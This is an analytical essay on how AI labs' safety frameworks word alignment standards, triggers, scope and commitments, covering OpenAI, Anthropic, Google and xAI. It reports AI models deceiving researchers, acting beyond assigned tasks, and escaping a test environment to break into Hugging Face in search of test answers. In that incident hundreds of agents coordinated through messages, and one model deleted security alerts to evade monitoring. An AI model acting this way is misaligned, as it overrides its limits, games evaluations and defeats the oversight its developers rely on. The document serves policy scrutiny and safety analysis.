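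By December, Anthropic's assessment was gloomier. Jack Lindsey, writing for the company's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the May results, in which some kinds of training carried over and others barely did, but it makes inferring good values from good scores hard to justify at present. Kutasov and colleagues did not make that inference. They wrote that Opus 4.5's score of 0% on the blackmail tests reflected the tests they had and did not guarantee safety elsewhere.

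### Why researchers want a narrow sense

Researchers have to decide what to count before they can run an experiment on "good values." Kutasov and colleagues could discover that reasons work better than examples only because they had chosen a few specific acts and measured how often models committed them. Intent alignment similarly narrows the problem to one engineers can work on, by setting aside what people ought to want and whether the model is competent.

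Some researchers object that "alignment" used to mean the whole problem of making powerful AI turn out well, and that using the name for one part makes the rest seem less urgent. Labs could also train their models to pass the tests, but they can reduce this risk. OpenAI built its test of how models respond to restrictions after it had finished training Astra, so Astra cannot have been trained on it. Anthropic has added tests based on its incidents, though these tests will become less informative if its training starts to resemble them.

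This argument is a good defence of using "aligned" in a system card that describes what was measured, but a much weaker defence of using it in a slogan that doesn't.

When "aligned" refers to something measured, a lab can also set a minimum standard for it, and OpenAI enforced one in September 2026. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that the company had confirmed it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised a Wall Street Journal report that the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October and expected it to be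 much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help, so the company probably lost something by withholding it.

The phrase "most aligned" could not have had this effect, because a model can be better aligned than every rival and still be unfit for release. In its safety update before Astra's launch, OpenAI had promised "a very high standard for alignment" for models with advanced hacking abilities, and the cancellation is good evidence that such a standard exists. But OpenAI does not appear to have published the score a model needs. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, outsiders could not tell whether the new model had met the standard its predecessor failed or OpenAI had lowered it.

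## When a safety rule applies: triggers and scope

OpenAI has not published the alignment score at which it withholds a model, but labs do publish many of the conditions under which their other safety rules apply. A rule's trigger is everything that must be true for a duty to begin, such as a model reaching a certain level of hacking ability. Its scope is the models, releases and uses it covers. A lab that promises strong safeguards does not have to apply them until a model meets the trigger and falls within the scope, so these conditions matter as much as the safeguards.

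### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model built for long tasks and the first model it treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no definitive evidence the model was this capable, but could not rule it out because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of its hacking tests. It applied the rating as a precaution and said it was "activating the associated safeguards".

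The dispute was about which safeguards those were. Three passages of the Preparedness Framework are relevant, and in each it matters whether long-range autonomy is mentioned. OpenAI defines long-range autonomy as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a cyberattack, without human direction.

| Passage | What OpenAI wrote | Is autonomy a condition? |
|---|---|---|
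| High cybersecurity, risk column | "In conjunction with" long-range autonomy, models that could get past OpenAI's technical controls could compromise its ability to manage all other risks | Yes, for this risk |
| High cybersecurity, safeguards column | "Require" safeguards against misalignment, at the High standard, "for large-scale internal deployment" | Not mentioned |
| Long-range autonomy, in a separate table | If a model is High or Critical in any tracked area, require a "misalignment" safeguards report | Yes, since the row is about models with this ability |

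Misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from causing severe harm on its own, and misuse safeguards to stop people from causing harm with it. OpenAI needed the misalignment safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex if High hacking ability is enough to trigger them, but could argue that it didn't need them if the model must also be capable of long-range autonomy.

OpenAI chose the narrower trigger. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" its wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that every internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed these safeguards. It said its "intended meaning" was that they were necessary only when the model also had long-range autonomy, and that it had no evidence yet that GPT-5.3-Codex did.

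In the same part of the card, OpenAI admits that it did not have robust tests of long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes such as TerminalBench, which measures how well a model works at a computer's command line. OpenAI also admits that it monitored its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, the document in which the company assesses whether its protections are sufficient.

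The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework, which California law had required it to follow since January. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the group's argument that OpenAI did not appear to have put the misalignment safeguards in place. The group also argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks unaided. If the rule was unclear, the group said, OpenAI should have clarified it before the release.

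Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the framework "doesn't look ambiguous to me". Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and Zvi Mowshowitz also found the language unambiguous, according to Gallagher's article, which is the Midas Project's own account of the case.

OpenAI told Nolan that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had completed the company's full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in the substitute tests. Internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group that oversees the framework, had confirmed that judgement.

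### Which reading is better?

The safeguards column strongly supports the critics. In it, OpenAI limited the protections against misuse to "external deployment" and those against misalignment to "large-scale internal deployment". It could have added a similar condition about autonomy but did not.

OpenAI's best evidence is in the risk column, where it describes two dangers: criminals attacking more targets more cheaply, and a model escaping OpenAI's controls. The misalignment safeguards address only the second, which OpenAI tied to long-range autonomy. Protecting against something a model cannot do would be wasted effort, so it is reasonable to think the drafters meant the autonomy condition to apply to these safeguards too. But a rule can still apply when the reason for it is absent, as a school speed limit does when a driver can see that there are no children in the street.

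The row on long-range autonomy also counts against OpenAI. It already covers a model that combines autonomy with High hacking ability, because cybersecurity is one of the tracked areas, so the cybersecurity row would add very little if it required the same combination. OpenAI could reply that it headed the autonomy column "Potential response", so the cybersecurity row at least turns a possible response into a firm requirement.

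The strongest evidence is in an appendix that featured less in the public argument. There OpenAI lists the claims it could make to show that its safeguards against misalignment are sufficient. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by evaluations showing that the model cannot act autonomously in the way the company fears. A lack of autonomy is therefore one way to satisfy the requirement, and it would be odd to list it if the requirement applied only to autonomous models. OpenAI calls the appendix illustrative, so it does not settle the matter, but it is good evidence of how the drafters thought the rule would work.

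The appendix also shows that the two readings are closer in practice than the argument suggested. Under either reading, OpenAI might need no extra protection against a model that clearly cannot act alone. The readings differ when it is unclear whether the model can. The critics' reading requires OpenAI to show that the model lacks autonomy, while under OpenAI's own reading the duty begins only once the model has demonstrated autonomy. Because OpenAI had no robust test for autonomy, whether it needed the extra protection depended on which reading applied.

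The evidence on GPT-5.3-Codex was mixed. It completed 12 of 15 simulated attacks on computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the results suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one simulation, the model set off too many alarms, found a key in a log file, used it to enter the security system and deleted the alerts. Evading a monitor is one of the skills listed in the risk column, though this was not misalignment, because OpenAI had told the model to attack that network. Testers from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours.

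However, the model solved none of the multi-stage attacks that the security company Irregular gave it under realistic constraints. OpenAI's simulated networks also lacked defenders who might have interrupted an attack. These results could neither establish nor rule out long-range autonomy as OpenAI defines it.

OpenAI had been similarly uncertain about the model's hacking ability and had chosen caution, treating the model as High because it could not rule out that rating. If it had treated autonomy the same way, the safeguards would have applied even under its own reading of the rule. This is the strongest point against the company because it doesn't depend on how the table's grammar is read.

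The critics therefore have the better reading, although Calvin was a little too sure that the text was clear. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an analysis that predates the dispute, lists misalignment safeguards among the consequences of a High cybersecurity rating, but qualifies this with "probably". So a specialist with no stake in the case read the rule as the critics later did, but with some doubt. That doubt is a weak defence for OpenAI, because it wrote the rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract term against the party that drafted it, partly because that party could have made it clear.

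OpenAI could have made its narrow reading explicit by adding "if the model is also capable of long-range autonomy" to one line. It deserves credit for disclosing that reading in the system card on the day of release, rather than waiting for a complaint. But it did so only when the broad reading would have required something of it, almost ten months after publishing the framework.

California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation when Nolan asked, and no official finding appears to have followed. OpenAI had promised that future versions of the framework would make its meaning explicit, but according to Not For Private Gain, as of September 2026 OpenAI had not updated the framework since April 2025.

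### Astra and the promise to halt

OpenAI's promise for models at the Critical level is shorter and more dramatic. Until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard, it will "halt further development". In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can do either of the following:

- Find and exploit previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended critical systems, without human help.
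- Devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal.

The meaning of this trigger became urgent in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The models were looking for the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has...*, quoted several critics who thought the models had met the Critical definition, including Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, and Calvin. OpenAI did not answer her questions about whether they had, but said it was conducting a thorough review.

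Johnston acknowledged that "all severity levels" left room for dispute, because the models might have needed to exploit a more serious class of flaw. The critics had a stronger case under the condition about new kinds of attack, because it does not contain that phrase. The models had received a narrow task and had devised an attack on another company by themselves. But OpenAI does not define a "hardened" target or say how original a "novel" strategy has to be. In August it said it had assessed Sol as High but did not explain how the break-in fitted that rating.

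Astra, which OpenAI said was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, was the real test of the promise to halt. OpenAI's posts of 7 August, 18 August and 1 September describe the following sequence of events.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| After the Hugging Face attack | Paused some frontier training for two weeks, including certain training for Astra |
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in Astra, and paused work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls |
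| 18 August | Kept its largest planned training run on hold while smaller-scale training continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
| 1 September | Rated Astra Critical and judged its safeguards sufficient for release |

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said it was pausing only the activities that fell short of the new controls. Some training and evaluation of Astra continued throughout August. Most people would take "halt further development" more broadly, to mean that all work on the model stops.

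OpenAI can answer that it never had to stop everything. The duty begins when a model reaches the Critical level, and on 7 August the company knew only that Astra might have reached it. By the time it made the formal finding on 1 September, it had already chosen its safeguards. On this reading, a lab decides when its own duty begins, and it can avoid a halt entirely by choosing its safeguards before it makes the finding. That sequence may be responsible, and OpenAI had tightened its controls well before the finding.

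The word "specified" is just as open to interpretation. In the framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any of its models became Critical. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI rated Astra Critical without doing so, and argues that the company was improvising protections when it should have been following standards it had already set. OpenAI could reply that an expectation is not a promise and that the rule does not require it to specify the safeguards in any particular place. It had described the main ones in public, including isolated test environments, restricted network access and monitoring of the model's reasoning. In its September post, it also named the two dangers these safeguards had to cover: malicious users and unauthorised actions by the model. But it did not give a minimum level of performance for any safeguard, so outsiders had no standard to judge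 them by.

OpenAI did slow down, however, and said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that meeting the new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company was also rewriting the framework, most of which dates to 2023.

A vague trigger also leaves a lab free to be cautious as well as lax, and OpenAI applied the Critical definition to itself more strictly than it had to. When its experts tested Astra on a well-defended browser, the model built an attack that escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. On a well-defended operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary account full control. OpenAI could have argued that these results did not amount to "many" systems or "all severity levels", and kept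 the rating at High. Instead it accepted the higher rating, along with restrictions that Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported could interrupt customers' legitimate work.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

A lab can avoid waiting for proof by including forecasts in a rule's trigger. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies if the speed-up is either observed or expected. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

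Five days earlier, METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate review, METR said Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

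METR described something that had already happened, while Anthropic based its declaration on what it expected to happen. Both can be right, because well-specified tasks are only part of what models do, and a company could double its progress on them without doubling its progress overall. Anthropic also considered its overall rate of progress, which is partly documented.

Because the trigger covers both cases, Anthropic has the same duties whichever basis it gives, but the basis affects whether it acted in time. If the acceleration METR measured was enough to meet the threshold, Anthropic had crossed it by October at the latest and was late to say so. If only the forecasts met it, Anthropic declared early, as a precautionary rule intends. Outsiders can't easily tell which is true, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said publishing it could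 help other developers speed up. That is a good reason for secrecy in this area, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement.

Labs also have reasons not to find that a model has crossed a threshold. Holden Karnofsky helped design Anthropic's original policy, under which such a finding could have forced the company to slow down. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. But his account suggests a trade-off in writing triggers, since outsiders can rely less on a lab to make a finding that has heavier consequences for it.

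### Google's Deep Think update

Labs update their models too often to repeat every test, so they need a rule for when old results still apply. Google's Frontier Safety Framework, in the passage Gallagher quotes, requires evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026 Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 that spends longer reasoning before it answers. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied. Google later added that it had run further safety evaluations, and that these had confirmed the model was "safe to launch".

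Google's first answer does not fit the wording of its rule, which is triggered by what an update can do. A mode can become much more capable even if the underlying model stays the same, and a score 2.7 times as high is a material increase in performance by any ordinary standard. Labs run new risk evaluations to learn whether a general improvement has carried over to dangerous tasks. That reason still applies here, even though Google could fairly object that visual puzzles reveal little about biological weapons or hacking, and that extra reasoning time may explain some of the gap.

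The later answer is much better for Google. The quoted passage requires Google to evaluate the update, which it did if the additional evaluations covered the right risks. The passage does not require Google to publish the results, so the company may have followed its rule in full without anyone outside being able to confirm it.

A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher takes this as a sign that Deep Think had already been running on the new model, which would mean users had access to an unannounced frontier model for seven days. The timing makes that plausible but does not prove it, since a company can prepare two releases at once. If she is right, Google's first answer was wrong about the facts as well as the rule.

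OpenAI's framework instead covers any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold that an existing Safeguards Report does not address. Tying new testing to danger rather than general performance is sensible, but the lab has to guess how dangerous an update is before testing it. One of OpenAI's examples is an incremental update with "unexpectedly significant" gains. The word "unexpectedly" is strange here, because gains that the company predicted could be just as dangerous. When it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, the Safety Advisory Group decides, and OpenAI's leaders appoint that group's members.

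### xAI's limit on dishonesty

A number ought to leave less room for argument than a word like "material". For example, under the Risk Management Framework it published in August 2025, xAI would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on the honesty benchmark MASK (xAI, 2025).

Six days later, xAI published its *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) for a new coding model. According to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, the card reports a dishonesty rate of 71.9% for the model, nearly 22 percentage points over the limit.

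These percentages measure dishonesty, so a higher figure is worse and 50% is a ceiling. Gallagher calls the 71.9% a "MASK score", which could sound like a good mark. She also writes that a later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, had an "honesty rate" of 49%, just below the threshold. That makes sense only if 49% was its dishonesty rate, because a model that was honest 49% of the time might have lied up to 51% of the time, which is over the limit.

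xAI released the coding model anyway, arguing that the MASK result did not "currently pose serious concerns" because the model was less capable than Grok 4 in areas with dangerous uses and the company did not expect people to use it widely as a "general-purpose assistant". The review, which quotes this reasoning, adds that xAI did not directly acknowledge that it had broken its framework. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that the company's own documents showed a violation.

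xAI's argument has some merit. MASK tests whether a model will state falsehoods under pressure, and fixing a bug may rarely create that kind of pressure, so a lab could reasonably decide that a test designed for assistants is a poor guide to coding tools. But honesty matters to programmers too, since they need to know whether the model really ran the tests it reports as passing. xAI also says in the card that the model interacts with users through the same conversational format as Grok 4. And xAI built it to use tools repeatedly to complete tasks. As Gallagher notes, the risk of losing control is arguably greater with a model that acts than with one that only talks.

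The exemption's main weakness is that xAI explained why coding models were different only after one had failed the test, so the limit did not stop the first model known to exceed it. In the framework's scope section, xAI also described its thresholds as ones that it "may utilize", which suggests that using them is optional. xAI could have defended the release on that basis, though it does not seem to have done so.

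### "Deployed", "internal" and "experimental"

Labs set different duties for different stages of a model's life, so the safeguards a model gets can depend on what its current stage is called. OpenAI's framework is an example of this in cybersecurity.

| Stage | Model rated High | Model rated Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Training and testing | Security controls, such as strict limits on who can reach the model | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk, with a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
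| Large-scale use by staff | Also safeguards against misalignment, though OpenAI says only for models with long-range autonomy | The same safeguards, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Public release | Also safeguards against misuse | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise the risk in public use |

The disputed safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex concern its use inside OpenAI, although "deployed" usually suggests a public launch and much of the argument was about the launch. If OpenAI's staff were using the model on a large scale, the company would have needed the safeguards even if it had delayed the launch for a year. Similarly, refusing to release a model does not remove the danger that it might act against the people testing it.

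The Hugging Face attack happened at the stage where a High rating requires the least. Not For Private Gain reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, copies of its models working on separate tasks, found a way to exchange messages, and that around 700 of them joined the attack. They took more than 17,000 actions over a weekend. The agents were taking a test, and OpenAI's framework does not make clear whether a test counts as deployment, even though hundreds of agents working inside a company's systems sound like large-scale internal deployment.

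The distinction affected which safeguards OpenAI used during testing. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors that read its models' reasoning "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". It had concentrated them on staff use and its main training runs because it considered these the riskiest work. In September OpenAI said its tests suggested that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the attack. It had not been using those safeguards on the models it was testing.

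Johnston argued that the attack also undermined OpenAI's defence from February. He told Nolan that models that had operated independently for days clearly had long-range autonomy, "so where are the safeguards now". He was right that OpenAI could no longer rely on a lack of autonomy for those models, which settled the trigger. The scope was still open to dispute, because whether OpenAI had broken the framework depended on whether a test counted as a deployment.

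"Experimental" can narrow a rule in a similar way. If a lab promises to test models before general release, it can offer one to a million people as an experiment or a preview and say that general release has not happened yet. OpenAI's framework avoids this problem on paper by covering every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, with no exception for previews. OpenAI counts a gradual release to wider groups as a possible safeguard, not as a reason to skip the others. It is less clear how such rules apply to a model that a lab keeps for research. OpenAI's two-week pause after the Hugging Face attack covered reinforcement learning on its latest models "intended for deployment", which depends on the company's plans, not on what a model can do.

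There are good reasons to treat these stages differently. Researchers have to remove some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so requiring full safeguards everywhere would make it harder to discover dangerous abilities early. A small training run that fails within an hour also does not need the same protection as a product with millions of users. But a model with advanced hacking skills can reach the outside world from a test, as OpenAI's models did.

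OpenAI's monitoring rules after the attack depend much less on these labels. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to every use with tools. If the monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot. In February, by contrast, OpenAI did not apply the safeguards because it was uncertain about a model's autonomy.

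## What a lab is bound to by a "commitment"

Even when a safety rule plainly applies, the lab may not have promised to follow it in all circumstances. Labs use "commitment" for firm promises, plans and hopes. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows the differences well because the company has published nine versions since September 2023. In February 2026, Anthropic removed the policy's best-known promise, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models.

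### Promises, intentions and forecasts

The verb in a commitment usually shows how firmly the lab has bound itself. The examples in this table come from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July.

| Type of statement | Typical wording | Example | How Anthropic could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional promise | "will" | Publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months | Let seven months pass without one |
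| Promise conditional on rivals | "will", plus a condition | Delay a very capable model until there is a strong case that it is safe, if no competitor is close | Press on despite a clear lead |
| Present intention | "aim to", "strive to" | Keep redactions in its risk reports to a minimum | Stop trying, which is hard to prove |
| Forecast | "expect" | Keep meeting its own recommended standard on known types of biological weapon | It can't, since a forecast is only right or wrong |

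A lab can also reserve a permission for itself with words such as "may adjust" or "might". The lab cannot violate such a permission, and the permission weakens every "will" statement it covers.

The verb alone can mislead, however. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reproduces a goal in which the company wrote that it "will establish" an in-house method of finding jailbreaks at least as good as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic added that it had "moderate confidence" of succeeding, and it describes all its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments". But the goal had a target date, 1 January 2027, and a standard for success, and Anthropic reported reaching it on 6 October 2026. An outsider can track a soft goal like this more easily than a firm promise to keep risk "acceptable".

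### The pause promise from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's original policy required a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model reached a capability threshold, such as the ability to help someone with a basic science degree make a biological weapon. Anthropic designed ASL-3 mainly to stop criminals and terrorists from misusing or stealing a model, and planned ASL-4 security to protect against theft by governments. If the safeguards were not ready in time, the company would have to stop.

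Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reproduces the pause sentence from 2023. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI, describes the exception that went with it. The 2025 wording is from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2*.

| Version | What Anthropic wrote about pausing | Exception or condition |
|---|---|---|
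| 1.0, September 2023 | "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment" of models if safeguards fall behind | An "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe |
| 2.2, May 2025 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Anthropic "might decide to lower" its safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent ones |
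| 3.0, February 2026 | No general promise to pause | Promises of delay only in situations that depend on competitors |
| 3.4, July 2026 | "we would strongly consider pausing", even outside those situations | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic widened the exception to its pause commitment before dropping the commitment altogether. In 2023 the exception covered something close to a wartime emergency. According to Williams and Freund, the second version of the policy, from October 2024, extended it to an ordinary competitor with weaker safeguards. From then on, the pause depended on what rivals did, but Anthropic disclosed this only in a footnote. If it lowered its safeguards under the exception, Anthropic would have had to acknowledge how dangerous AI systems, including its own, had become and press the US government to act.

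Anthropic could also rewrite the policy. Under version 2.2, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, proposed changes. The board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body that also received the company's safety reports. Anthropic had to publish the new text before it took effect and log the differences. Version 3.4 keeps this procedure, except that Anthropic may publish on the day a change takes effect. Version 2.2 also let either of the two officials who proposed changes decide what any "unintentionally ambiguous" passage meant.

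Anthropic used this power several times before 2026, and some of the changes came shortly before a rule would have become demanding:

- In its first year it finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, explaining in its version history (Anthropic, 2026) that the shorter one encouraged rushed work.
- In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. It activated ASL-3 two months later, when it would otherwise have needed tests for ASL-4.
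- On 14 May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that few employees could steal a model and that such a theft would add little risk.

Anthropic logged every change, and each had a plausible reason. Still, Mowshowitz has grounds to complain that the requirements changed somewhat "when inconvenient".

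### What version 3.0 removed and added

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter, and more powerful models were available by the time it ended. The second reason was that governments had moved slowly. The third was that one company might be unable to build the highest safeguards. The research organisation RAND had called its top security level, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, "currently not possible".

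All this stemmed from a collective action problem, in which everyone would gain if all developers were cautious, but a developer that was cautious alone would lose. If Anthropic stopped while careless developers carried on, those developers would set the pace of AI development, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

So Anthropic divided its old obligations into two lists, one of what it plans to do whatever others do and one of what it thinks the whole industry should do. It "cannot commit" to following the industry list on its own. The lists can differ widely. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to design a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses. It recommends that the industry make a strong argument that even well-funded attackers could not misuse or steal the model,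 which would probably require security against state-level theft.

The rewrite removed the general promise to pause and the series of future safety levels. It also removed a promise that, once a model could do an entry-level researcher's job, Anthropic would write an "affirmative case", an argument that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards. It did, however, weaken the promise of stronger ones later.

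In exchange, Anthropic added three things.

The Frontier Safety Roadmap lists Anthropic's public goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy. Anthropic grades its own progress and promises to strive not to weaken a goal merely because the company is failing to meet it.

**Risk Reports** cover Anthropic's public models, as well as models that only its staff use if those add significantly to certain risks. Anthropic must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. If a decision to go ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Trust must approve the report. The reports can be frank. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judged it "very unlikely" that its models had a severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about, but it judged catastrophic harm from such a flaw only "somewhat likely to be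 mitigated".

**External review.** An outside reviewer must comment publicly on a report if it covers a "highly capable" model and the public version has significant redactions. Anthropic's own officers, board or Trust decide whether the redactions are significant. A model is "highly capable" if it is past the threshold for AI-accelerated research. Anthropic said in November that it had met that threshold, so this duty may apply now or soon.

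Anthropic has continued to both tighten and loosen the policy. In April it gave the Trust the power to demand an external review and to approve the reviewers. In July it stopped guaranteeing the unredacted report to all staff with regular clearance and instead promised it to at least 200 employees, citing the company's growth and the sensitivity of some information.

### Promises that depend on competitors

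Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) also has an appendix of commitments related to competitors. To see how they work in the current text, suppose Anthropic builds a model that can do the work of all its researchers, but the company cannot yet show that spies couldn't steal it.

- If the nearest competitor is clearly years behind, Anthropic must delay until it can make a strong case for safety or no longer believes it has a significant lead.
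- If several competitors are close and all of them can show they have contained the risk, Anthropic must match their protections, and delay until it does.
- If one close competitor is careless, neither duty applies.

The duty to wait therefore no longer applies in a race against a careless rival, the situation people worry about most. Anthropic reasons that waiting would then achieve little except to put the careless company ahead. That may be right, but if other developers adopt the same wording, one reckless developer can release them all from their promises.

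Anthropic also decides which situation it is in. A duty to delay applies only if it has "clear evidence" that nobody else is close, or "strong evidence" that every close competitor is careful, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. Rivals hide their best models and their security arrangements, so by default neither duty is likely to apply. In the remaining cases, Anthropic promises a significant effort to match any much better safeguard that a competitor has and that it could copy at similar cost, but it doesn't promise to delay anything.

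Williams and Freund say the change reverses Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards and reserve the right to weaken them if rivals did not keep up. It now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if rivals strengthen theirs or if it is clearly ahead. The two approaches could lead to the same safeguards if everyone's behaviour were known, but when it is uncertain, the starting point usually determines the outcome.

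### Was it ever a promise?

Holden Karnofsky helped devise the idea of such policies in 2023 and led work on version 3.0 after joining Anthropic. He maintains that a voluntary pause was never a main aim. The policies were meant to speed up companies' work on safeguards, to test rules that governments might later adopt, and to build agreement about the dangers. None of that required an unbreakable promise, and early descriptions of the idea allowed for exceptions if others raced ahead. But he wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of a unilateral commitment.

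The pressure Karnofsky described, to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, came partly from unachievable goals. Protecting a model against the best state hackers, for example, could have meant pausing for years. He contrasts this with blocking requests for help with biological weapons, which was difficult but achievable. The policy got many departments to cooperate on that work, which they might otherwise have neglected. In his view, a lab should set ambitious but achievable targets, because impossible ones distort its judgement of risk.

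Few of the critics argue that Anthropic should now pause just because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, one of the most persistent, called the old policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. He objects that the company benefited from a promise and should answer for breaking it. He cites an exchange, reproduced by Mowshowitz, that began with a complaint that the policy did not make clear when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the sentence about pausing, and called such criticism lazy. Habryka also says that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied them to the mast, as Ulysses was tied so that he could not follow the Sirens.

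After the rewrite, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy stated clearly where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. That is a fair reading of his words taken individually. But someone who asks when a company will stop wants to know what it will do, and learns very little from a line the company can move when it gets there.

Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee who supports version 3.0, wrote that no version of the policy was particularly clear about what a "commitment" was. He conceded that much of the 2023 text, and many employees' statements about it, made the promises sound far more "ironclad" than they proved to be, and that this showed poor judgement, including his own. When Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, charged that Anthropic had used the promises to recruit people worried about safety, Thomas agreed that they had played some part. He disputed the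 charge that they had helped to hold off regulation, saying the intention was to make such rules easier to write into law.

Williams and Freund disliked the update at first but later changed their minds. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the promise, pause, and fall behind. It could keep the promise but use its exception, which would tempt it to understate how much risk it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why, which they prefer. They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Releasing a model in breach of a pause promise would have caused an outcry, and they doubt that admitting high risk in a report will have the same effect. They add that Anthropic could easily have made more unilateral commitments, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases models above a certain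 capability.

The critics have the better case on what the words meant. Karnofsky is right that Anthropic had always reserved the power to revise its rules, but that differs from a promise that holds only if rivals cooperate, which Anthropic could have written in 2023. He is more convincing on whether the old rules were good, and even Habryka partly agrees with him.

### Applying the four tests

Anthropic's promise to pause could be read broadly or narrowly. If a model became too capable for its safeguards while a competitor ignored such limits, the broad reading required Anthropic to stop, while the narrow reading let it lower the requirement. The narrow reading has less support in version 1.0, because the exception there covered only extreme emergencies.

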